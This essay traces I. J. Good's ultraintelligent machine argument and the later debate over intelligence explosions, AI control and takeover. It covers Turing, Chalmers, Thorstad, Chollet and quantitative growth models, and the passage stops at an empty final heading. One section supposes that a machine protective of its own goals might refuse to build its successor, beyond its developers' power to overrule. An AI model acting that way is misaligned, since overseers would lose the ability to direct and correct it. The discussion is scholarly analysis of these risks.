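# Whether an ultraintelligent machine could be controlled, and the risk that careless developers build the first one

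## Good's ultraintelligent machine and the questions it raised

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965) made an argument that still frames the debate over whether people could control intelligent machines. His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

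During the Second World War, Good broke German codes at Bletchley Park, where he was chief statistician to Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computing. He also worked there with some of the first electronic computers. His 1965 paper grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, and most of it concerns how a brain stores and recalls meanings. The intelligence explosion takes up about a page near the beginning. Good admitted that all of it was speculative, and he offered no blueprint. He thought it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction had made the point about control.

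Many people who quote the passage leave out the condition. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that they almost always do, and that they also omit the paper's startling first sentence. "Almost always" is a little strong, since the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted the condition in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay that did much to spread the idea. Good himself left the condition out when he repeated, in his paper's conclusions, that the machine would be the last invention people need make.

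Cutting the condition turns a conditional promise into a plain forecast. In Good's version, people benefit only if the machine cooperates. The condition is also odd because the machine would have to explain to its builders how to control it. Good did not suppose that they would already know.

### From Utopia or extermination to extinction

Good had the idea of the explosion before 1965. In his footnotes, he traced it to a book review he had published in 1951, and he spelled it out in a lecture at IBM's research laboratory on 17 December 1958. The lecture was about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network (a machine built from simple units that loosely imitate nerve cells) designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. At the end of the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he imagined somebody building a good enough machine, at a cost of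 perhaps 100 million dollars, and using it to design a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would then clearly occur, and that people would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work.

Good thought that whether this led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he wrote, would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. Researchers now call this alignment, the match between a machine's aims and what its makers or users want. Good offered no method for achieving it.

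Good worried that the world might pass very quickly from having no good machine to having a great many excellent ones, because he thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it came near some critical size. He therefore favoured simulating intelligence piecemeal on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and let people adapt. He estimated that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years.

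Three years later, Good was more optimistic in his 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could then probably reach the level of a human baby, and spending a small percentage more would produce a baby Newton or better. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good predicted that science would then develop explosively, meaning far faster than any science had before.

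Good guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, though he allowed that it might. He also foresaw overpopulation as disease disappeared and unemployment as cheap robots took over the work, and he expected the machines to propose solutions to the problems they had caused. Rivalry between countries hardly worried him. He ultimately wanted a single machine under the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, he thought the two machines would presumably meet at a summit conference and decide to join together, though it is hard to tell how far he was joking.

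Good's 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good never argued for this at length. He said the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely and might solve both the social problems it created and older ones. Barrat connects the sentence with the dangers of the period, above all nuclear war, and with Good's experience of computers that had helped to defeat Germany.

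Even so, the 1965 paper is less cheerful than its first line. Good tried to estimate the machine's value, starting from another scholar's claim that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. An ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be enormous and negative. He raised the possibility that the human race would become redundant, and he asked whether a machine might feel pain and whether its owners might rightly dismantle it once it was obsolete.

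Good later gave more attention to the dangers. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still expected the machine within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with the risks. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early writing on AI as a possible catastrophe, quotes more of the article. In the quoted passages, Good doubted that being ready to cut the power supply would be enough, and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. He also judged that a world where machines without consciousness had replaced people would have zero value, which was better than the negative value of a society where a few live in luxury and most in misery. By 1982 he was suggesting that people might build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems, including ethical ones, that stood in the way of designing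 an ethical machine.

Good's last comment on the subject dates from 1998, when he was 82. The Computer Society of the IEEE, an association of engineers, gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote a playful one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Years later Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant for decades, told Barrat about it and gave him a copy. In it Good recalled the opening sentence of the 1965 paper, attributed it to the Cold War, and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over, and wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings".

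Barrat's description of this as a U-turn seems too strong, given that the evidence is a few lines in a light-hearted biography that has reached the public through one writer, and that Good claimed only to "suspect". Good had listed extermination as a possible outcome since the 1958 lecture. By 1998 he gave it more weight and saw a different cause. In 1959 he thought the outcome depended on the aims people gave the machines. In 1998 he didn't mention aims and blamed the race between countries, a rivalry that in 1962 he had expected the machines to end at a summit. He seems to have believed in the explosion throughout, and to have kept predicting it too early.

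### Turing's two talks of 1951

Turing had spoken about the same danger in two BBC radio talks in 1951. Later writers easily confuse the talks, which make different general points.

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing (1951) mainly defended the view that one can reasonably describe a digital computer as a brain. The BBC broadcast the talk on 15 May and repeated it on 3 July, as part of a series on automatic calculating machines. Turing mentioned danger only in passing, in a remark that the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*: if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Turing supposed for the sake of argument that people might hold the machines down, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that even then humanity would feel greatly humbled. He did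 not claim that turning off the power would work.

In the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) went much further. It was broadcast on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC made at its Manchester studio, with a panel to answer the speaker. Turing said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so people should expect them "to take control" at some stage. He referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, the Victorian novel in which Samuel Butler imagined machines displacing their makers.

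Neither talk contains Good's argument. Turing's machines overtake people by learning and by talking to each other, but he did not develop the idea of a machine that designs its successor. The mathematician John von Neumann came closer in 1949. In a passage that lukeprog's timeline reproduces, he argued that above a certain critical size automata could produce automata more complex than themselves, and that the process could become "explosive". Good and Turing had talked about intelligent machines at Bletchley, so a handful of people probably already shared some of these ideas. Good's contribution was to tie the explosion to a definition and add the condition about control.

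### What counts as ultraintelligent

Good's definition requires the machine to far surpass the cleverest person alive in every intellectual activity. A machine that proved theorems better than any mathematician but wrote worse than a competent novelist would not qualify. The machine does not need a body, consciousness or a will of its own. The definition also implies nothing about the machine's aims, which is why Good needed a separate clause about docility.

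Present-day writers usually say "superintelligence" instead, a word largely popularized by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom's working definition, as Wilks reports it, covers intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds across "many very general cognitive domains", and Bostrom concedes that it is vague. "Many" is weaker than Good's "all", so the theorem-prover that writes poor prose might qualify if it were outstanding in enough other fields. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set the bar higher than Good did. They wrote of systems whose abilities far surpass those of humanity as a whole, whereas Good compared his machine with one person at a time. Most of the arguments about control hold under any of these definitions, since each describes a machine that could outthink the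 people meant to supervise it.

A machine can outperform everyone in a single field without being considered intelligent, as calculators have in arithmetic for decades. Good saw the same problem in chess, where a program might defeat a grandmaster simply because its memory held an opening trap. He called that a hollow victory and suggested shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game so that stored openings would be useless.

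A harder case is Watson, the IBM system that won the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Bostrom imagined enlarging it until it contained the Library of Congress, and held that a system that knew far more than any person and thought vastly faster would be at least weakly superintelligent. Wilks disagreed, arguing that Watson owed much of its success to pressing the button sooner than its human rivals could. He said it searched a fixed set of documents with shallow techniques and understood none of them. Wilks has the stronger argument by Good's standard, because a bigger library would not have enabled Watson to design a better machine.

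Wilks makes a similar point about speed, which Bostrom counts as one form of superintelligence, alongside the pooling of many minds and quality of thought. A machine that reasoned exactly like an average engineer but a million times faster would finish a career's worth of work in a morning, and for many purposes it would beat any living engineer. It is less clear whether it would ever see what the best living engineer can see, and Wilks denies that greater speed by itself brings better thinking. Good's definition requires the machine to outdo the cleverest people at the activity, by whatever means, so speed alone is not enough to meet it.

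Human-level AI lies between the specialist systems and the ultraintelligent machine. The term has no settled definition, but it usually means a machine that can do roughly the same range of intellectual work as a capable person, about as well. Many people call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In August 1962 the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden said on British television that building such a machine would be pointless, because there is an easier and more usual way of making human brains. Good agreed that a machine with ordinary attainments would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build one at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". Muehlhauser and Salamon likewise treat human-level AI as a stage that leads fairly rapidly to something far beyond it. Good gave no calculation for his figure, which was a guess. If it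 was badly wrong, human-level machines could exist for a long time before there was any machine to which his argument applies.

### How present AI models work

The debate today centres on large language models. Each is an artificial neural network with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings, called weights. Developers first train the network to predict the next fragment of a passage, using an enormous quantity of text and other data. After each attempt, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet very useful as an assistant. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens the tendencies that earned high scores. The scores come from human raters, other models or automatic checks,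 such as whether a program runs. To turn a model into an agent, developers connect it to tools and run it in a loop. The model receives a goal and writes out an action, such as a search or a computer command. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. Developers can run many copies at once and let them exchange messages.

By late 2026 the strongest of these agents could complete programming work that takes a skilled person many hours, and solve some mathematical problems that specialists had tried and failed to solve. People still set the direction of AI research, and experts disagreed about whether any model yet matched a capable person in all kinds of intellectual work.

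Good anticipated a fair amount of this. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network, perhaps with tiny radio transmitters connecting the neurons. It would learn from positive and negative reinforcement much as a child does, be fluent in ordinary language and have a conventional computer at its disposal. Developers who build machines this way choose the data, the tasks and the scoring, but they don't write the model's behaviour line by line, and nobody can confidently determine its aims by inspecting its weights. To give a machine "the aim of serving human beings", they therefore have to train it and then check, as best they can, what the training produced.

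### Will it explode, can people control it, and who will build it?

Good made a prediction, stated a condition and, in 1998, expressed a fear about rivalry, and each is now debated separately. The debate about the prediction is over whether there would be an intelligence explosion. Good wrote "unquestionably", but his argument assumes that each machine can design a better one and that the improvements keep coming quickly, and either assumption could be wrong.

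Good's condition raises the question of whether people could actually direct, correct and stop the resulting machine. This question is more separate from the question of how fast machines would improve than Good suggests. People might gradually lose control of machines that improve slowly, over decades, while machines that improve very fast might remain obedient throughout.

Good's late remark about competition raises the further question of who will build the machine. If control is possible but slow and expensive to achieve, much depends on whether the first developer to succeed has taken the trouble, and a developer afraid of losing a race has a reason not to. A developer could also neglect control without malice, through ignorance, haste or indifference. A more careful rival's method of control would not help if the careless developer did not use it.

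## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Good's argument takes only a couple of sentences, and they contain more steps than he marked. With one unstated step filled in, it runs:

1. Somebody builds a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than any human can.
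4. Humans designed the machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The new machine is a better designer still, and the step repeats.
6. Human intelligence falls far behind.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied the fourth step in *The Singularity*, probably the most careful statement of the argument. Hardly anyone disputes that designing machines takes intellect, but the rest of the argument follows only with some extra assumptions. A better designer doesn't always produce a better design, just as a genius plays noughts and crosses no better than a child who already plays it perfectly. If the best machine that people can build were close to the best possible machine, an ultraintelligent designer would only get there sooner. The argument also assumes that the machine would design what it could design, which requires the materials, the time and the inclination to carry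 on.

### Chalmers's stricter version

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each claim holds "absent defeaters", meaning unless disaster, disinclination or deliberate prevention stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. He allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step, which is slower than the word "explosion" suggests to most people.

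Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect AI at all. The brain appears to be a biological machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. A reader who thinks the mind depends on non-physical processes, or that evolution got extraordinarily lucky, can reject these arguments. Chalmers finds neither view likely but doesn't consider the matter settled.

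The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers asks whether the method is extendible, meaning that its users can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but he notes that getting better at it would not produce more intelligent children. Emulating a brain more exactly just gives a closer copy of that brain. He did expect machine learning, which produced today's AI models, to be extendible. A model that only imitated human writing might stall near the level of the writers, but reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lets it learn things that no writer showed it.

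The step from AI+ to AI++ uses Good's own reasoning. Chalmers calls the first AI+ "AI₁", its creator "AI₀", and the difference in intelligence between them δ. If AI₁ can create a machine more intelligent than itself by at least δ, and each later machine can do the same, the series eventually reaches AI++. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio, which ensures that the steps add up to a large increase. The argument depends on his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

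Whether there is an intelligence explosion depends on how much each machine improves on its maker. If every machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers gives an example of how the thesis might fail, in which the gains are 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. No machine in that series is ever more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. In both cases every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, but only the steady 10 per cent gains produce an explosion.

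Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one kind of system that people can build, and only over the number of generations required.

### Double the cost, and von Neumann's critical size

Good's 1962 essay gives some of his reasons for guessing that going beyond human level would only double the cost. He wrote that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but that only about a million of those years went into human forms, which is why he placed the hard part at the level of a lizard. He also estimated the machine's cost from its components, starting from the roughly ten billion neurons in the human cortex. Newton's brain was presumably not much bigger than anyone else's, so by this method a machine as intelligent as Newton would cost little more than one as intelligent as an average person.

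This reasoning shows at most that a machine could match the most intelligent humans. In a note to the same essay, Good considered whether a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organise and become "mentally unbalanced", as businesses and countries can be too large. He preferred more mundane explanations for why people aren't cleverer, such as that a larger head would make them top-heavy, which wouldn't limit a machine.

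Experience with neural networks gives his figure little support. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) points to scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its size and to the data and computing power used to train it. The error falls as a power of these inputs, so each doubling removes a similar and usually small fraction of the remaining error. Doubling the inputs therefore seems to bring only a modest improvement. But prediction error is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and a small drop in it might matter a great deal for design.

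John von Neumann's idea of a critical size, from his 1949 lectures on automata, addresses a different objection, that a machine must always be more complicated than anything it makes because it has to contain the plans for the product as well as the tools. Factory machinery is usually more complicated than its products, but living things have offspring as complex as themselves, and over many generations evolution has produced more complex organisms.

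Von Neumann imagined a general-purpose constructor that works from a separate coded description. The constructor builds whatever the description specifies, and another component copies the description and puts the copy into the new machine. An automaton with too few parts can't do all this and can only build machines simpler than itself. Above a critical size, an automaton can build a duplicate of itself or, given a longer description, something more complicated.

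So a machine need not be inferior to its maker. But von Neumann's threshold concerns the power to construct, and a more complicated machine isn't necessarily more intelligent. Something still has to produce the description of a better machine. In evolution, random changes and natural selection produce it, while Good's argument requires the machine's intelligence to do so.

Chalmers sets his own threshold, the takeoff point, at which a system can create something more intelligent than itself. He thinks humans have probably reached it already. He also thinks the series could in principle begin with a machine well below human level overall, as long as it was good at improving itself. In that case, the explosion could start before anyone built a machine that met Good's definition.

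### One designer against a whole community

No single person designs a modern computer. Chip designers, programmers, toolmakers and mathematicians each know a small part of the work, and they rely on what earlier generations wrote down. A machine could be better than each of them individually and still be less capable than all of them together, in which case it could not design a better machine than people can.

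In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet observes that none of the billions of human brains that have come and gone has designed an intelligence greater than itself (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). He concludes that a single brain can't do it on its own. But communities hadn't done it either when he wrote, so the same record counts against them. The record also doesn't show what an ultraintelligent brain could do, because none of those brains was ultraintelligent.

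The best reply is that the machine could also be a community, made up of many copies. Good noted in 1962 that linked machines would have an advantage over human committees, whose members have to communicate by speech, which is slow. He added that if the links were tight enough, whether there was one machine or several would be a matter of definition. Bostrom calls a system made up of many smaller intellects a collective superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to his book, such a system is especially good at tasks that divide into parts.

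Only some design work can be split up this way. A thousand copies can search a thousand programs for errors at once, but they can't build a chip factory a thousand times faster, and copies of one model may all overlook the same thing. The reply also changes the premise. To start the explosion, the machines that can run on the available computers must together be better at design than the human research community with all its tools. A developer with one ultraintelligent machine that was too expensive to copy would have the equivalent of one brilliant researcher, and might have to wait some time for an intelligence explosion.

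### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Chollet also doubts that intelligence is a single thing that could explode. In his summary of the essay, which Florent Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because a brain is one piece of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He thinks human intelligence is largely in civilization rather than in brains, and that people's environment is what now holds them back.

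Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), three researchers affiliated with Google, take a similar view in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an article in *Science*. They describe intelligence as having many dimensions and doubt that "human scale" has a clear meaning, since human intelligence is already collective. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system without understanding what it did for the economy. They consider the system, in its functioning, to have been more intelligent than he was.

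Chalmers had anticipated the objection with a version of the argument that drops the word "intelligence". It requires an ability G such that systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with G. Programming might be one, since a better programmer can write a program that programs better still. The argument also requires an ability H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, and a large enough increase in G must always bring some increase in H. If people can create systems with more G than they have, then unless something prevents it, G will explode and H will grow too.

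The reply works, but it limits the conclusion to each capacity H that can be shown to grow with G. Chalmers finds such growth more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy, and he suggests that wisdom might follow G less closely than calculation does. Machines might become extraordinary programmers and chip designers while remaining ordinary diplomats. Such machines would not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, but they could still be very hard to control.

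### Improvements may get harder to find

Chollet accepts that machines can help to improve machines. In an interview published as AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he says this doesn't typically end in an explosion, because no system exists in isolation and improving one part of it makes another part the bottleneck. He gives science as his example.

Thorstad develops this kind of objection at length. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty drugs approved by American regulators, but by the 2000s it yielded fewer than one. The productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad sees no reason why machine researchers should escape this decline, since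 they would face the same increasingly hard problems.

A single component that can't be improved can also limit the whole system. If designers speed up nine-tenths of a program's work without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the program will run at most ten times faster. Rapid growth also tends to slow. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that extended the accelerating growth of world population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

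Chalmers's main argument against diminishing returns is the example of Turing. He suggests that a small advantage in design ability over an average human allowed Turing to design a computer, where the average human would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad's criticism is convincing. Turing is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so the example can't show that gains would stay proportionate through a long series of improvements. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much less able to design a computer. It also isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

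A stronger reply starts from Thorstad's own figures. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive, but the number of transistors on a chip still doubled about every two years because companies kept adding money and researchers. In Good's argument, the machines are the added researchers. The outcome then depends on whether research labour grows faster than the difficulty of the research, which is partly an empirical question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long defended the idea of an explosion, treats it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as a problem about the returns from reinvesting intelligence, and he calls that problem open.

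Thorstad's evidence on performance is harder to assess. He cites a survey that found exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. But chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. Under the usual formula, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Chalmers concedes that his argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a rescaled version of it. It is therefore difficult for either side to prove its case from the shape of a performance curve.

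Thorstad is also attacking a very strong claim, that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He allows that diminishing returns may not greatly threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. An advance of that size might be enough to make control difficult, because a machine moderately better than its supervisors at programming and persuasion could cause them serious trouble.

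### Whether a machine would build its replacement

Good saw in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better machine to replace it. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. This works if the machine regards the enlarged version as itself. Even then, a machine that cared about its present goals might hesitate if it expected the changes to alter them.

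Chalmers takes the problem more seriously than Good did, and thinks that a lack of motivation, or a contrary motivation, is the thing most likely to prevent an explosion. Designers might deliberately make an AI+ that was not inclined to create successors, or the machine might work out that creating them was not in its interests. One objection is that a single willing machine is enough. Chalmers thinks this may well be right if that machine comes first, but that other machines may be able to stop it if it comes later.

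People might also refuse to build AI+. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent the creation of AI+, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to create it first.

The objection applies only if a machine cares about its own survival or has goals beyond its assigned task. Developers today assign research tasks to their agents, and an agent without such concerns has no reason to refuse to work on its successor. Refusal becomes likely when a machine has strong aims of its own and doubts whether the successor would share them. If its developers could not overrule the refusal, they would already have lost some control over the machine, whether or not an intelligence explosion followed.

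### Fast, far and in one place

People often conflate three conclusions: that machine intelligence will grow fast, that it will go far beyond the human level, and that all this will happen in one place. An argument for one may not support the others.

Chalmers distinguishes how fast intelligence grows from how much it grows, using an argument that Yudkowsky made in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers, and that the designers are machines running on those same computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The laws of physics would stop this at some point, but even without them the process would only produce faster machines. If the doublings also raised intelligence by 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, the machines would go through infinitely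 many generations in four years and end up about 21 per cent more intelligent than when they started. Intelligence could also grow a great deal slowly. If it rose by a steady 10 per cent per generation, with thirty years between generations, machines would become a hundred times as intelligent in a little under fifteen centuries.

The distinction between how fast machines improve and how far they improve matters for claims that the explosion has begun. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), leading figures in the industry believe that machines are starting to accelerate their own evolution. If they are right, progress is getting faster, but it could still level off, as population growth did. Muehlhauser and Salamon, however, use "intelligence explosion" for a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans, which is a claim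 about how far the improvement goes.

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had a debate on the blog they then shared, mainly about whether an intelligence explosion would happen in one place. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools improved one another so well that it expected to outgrow the rest of the economy, and asked whether anyone should invest in it. He compared it with the work of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who hoped to use computer tools to build better computer tools. Engelbart was very influential, but his group never got far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected machine intelligence to develop similarly, with many firms contributing improvements and buying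 or copying one another's.

Yudkowsky thought that a mind able to rewrite itself would be different from a company with good tools, because each improvement would directly improve the system making the next one. His precedent was the first self-copying molecule, whose descendants took over the planet. Much of the disagreement is about what the improvements would be like. If progress consists of many small advances that others can copy or buy, it will tend to spread. If it depends on a few large insights, or on changes that are useful only inside the system that made them, the first developer could get far ahead. Fast progress alone doesn't determine which of these happens, and Hanson himself thought that machine intelligence could make the whole world economy grow much faster than it ever has.

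Evans and colleagues expect intelligence to grow in many places, more like a city, through billions of people interacting with still larger numbers of AI agents. They call the picture of a single mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". Earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, they argue, came from new ways of combining minds rather than from better individual brains. They also cite their own experiments on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which produce something like an internal debate among different perspectives as they work. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, the results indicated that it helped cause the models' greater accuracy on hard problems.

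These findings support the view that good reasoning is social, but they don't show that an explosion would be spread among many owners. If one model can hold a debate among several perspectives, a single company can run the whole debate on its own computers. It could also run a million cooperating agents. Evans and colleagues worry that the idea of a single godlike mind leads governments to adopt policies against "a technology that may never exist". But if one company owned all the agents, it would still decide how carefully to run them, even though they weren't a single mind.

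## How fast self-improvement could run: models and measurements

Whoever owns the agents, the speed at which they could improve their successors depends on whether research labour grows faster than research gets harder. The economist Charles Jones published a model of that contest in 1995. He meant it for technology in general, and several groups now apply it to AI. Its central equation is

dA/dt = δ × E^λ × A^(1−β)

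where A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, E is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant.

The exponent λ describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β describes how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, once technology has improved fourfold, the same researchers achieve only half the percentage growth they did at first. If β is above zero and the number of human researchers is fixed, percentage growth keeps falling.

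Now suppose that AI systems can do all the work of a human researcher, and that the stock of computers stays fixed. If A measures how efficiently the systems run, doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many of them. Research labour is then proportional to A, and putting a multiple of A in place of E gives

dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

The constant k absorbs δ and the number of computers. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if p is above 1. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort, which is above 1 exactly when p is. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, A grows exponentially when r is 1, and growth slows when r is below 1.

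In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses r for the exponent p instead of the ratio. The two quantities pass 1 at the same point but usually differ elsewhere. For example, when λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.5.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. They base this on OpenAI's capacity to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day and on one set of tests in which models used roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that fills a researcher's working day.

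Counting workers like this assumes that more of them can make up for lower ability. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that such a model implies enough first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ord says the model really describes a "labour explosion". He treats it as something of a lower bound, because the machines could also work on becoming more intelligent.

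### Three worked cases

Suppose that β is 0.5, A starts at 1 and k is 1.1 a year, which means that A initially grows at a pace that would triple it in a year. Solving the equation gives a growth rate at time t of k / (1 − (p − 1)kt). Three values of r then lead to very different futures:

| r | λ | p | Growth rate | Rise in A by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | Ten times higher after about 8 years | 10 billion-fold |
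| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | Ten times higher after about 1.6 years | 100-fold |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Halves in about 9 years | About 1,000-fold |

With r at 1.2, A has to rise ten billion-fold before progress is ten times faster, and it would probably reach a physical or practical limit long before that. An r slightly above 1 therefore doesn't guarantee what most people would call an explosion. A "fizzling" r of 0.8 still gives a thousandfold improvement in nine years, compared with about 22,000-fold under steady exponential growth.

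An observer would struggle to distinguish the milder cases after the first year. With r at 1.2, the growth rate is about 12 per cent higher after a year, and with r at 0.8 it is about 10 per cent lower. Current measures of AI progress are too crude to detect differences of that size reliably. Only the case with r at 2 would be obvious, because its growth rate more than doubles in the first year.

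### How Chan and colleagues reach a year and a half

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. They conclude that after full automation the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. This seems puzzling because the worked cases took eight years with an r of 1.2, and slightly longer than Chan and colleagues' estimate even with an r of 2.

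In their supplement, they average across the three subfields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and λ exceeds β by 0.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. A tenfold speed-up takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, from estimates of how fast software improvements alone reduce the computing power needed for training. The second takes about 3.4 months, the third about 2.6, and all nine about 17.

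The speed-up depends on the difference between λ and β and on the starting pace, and r alone doesn't determine either. With r at 1.39 but β and k as in the worked cases, a tenfold speed-up would take a little over four years. Raising β to 1.01 while keeping r the same doubles the difference between λ and β, which cuts the time to about two years. The faster starting pace accounts for the rest of the reduction.

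The λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. The versions of the model that Ord and Tadepalli use don't allow λ above 1. Setting λ to 1 and keeping r at 1.39 would lengthen the 17 months to nearly two years, which is still very fast.

The uncertainty about r matters much more. The 90 per cent credible intervals for the three subfields are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so r could easily be below 1 in two of them. The central figures may also be wrong. Computing power grew quickly during the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates of r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by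 counting authors on published papers, a rough proxy that could err either way. Economists have checked these equations against growth of a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether they hold at the speeds in question. Chan and colleagues list all these problems themselves, and add that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits.

### Generation time

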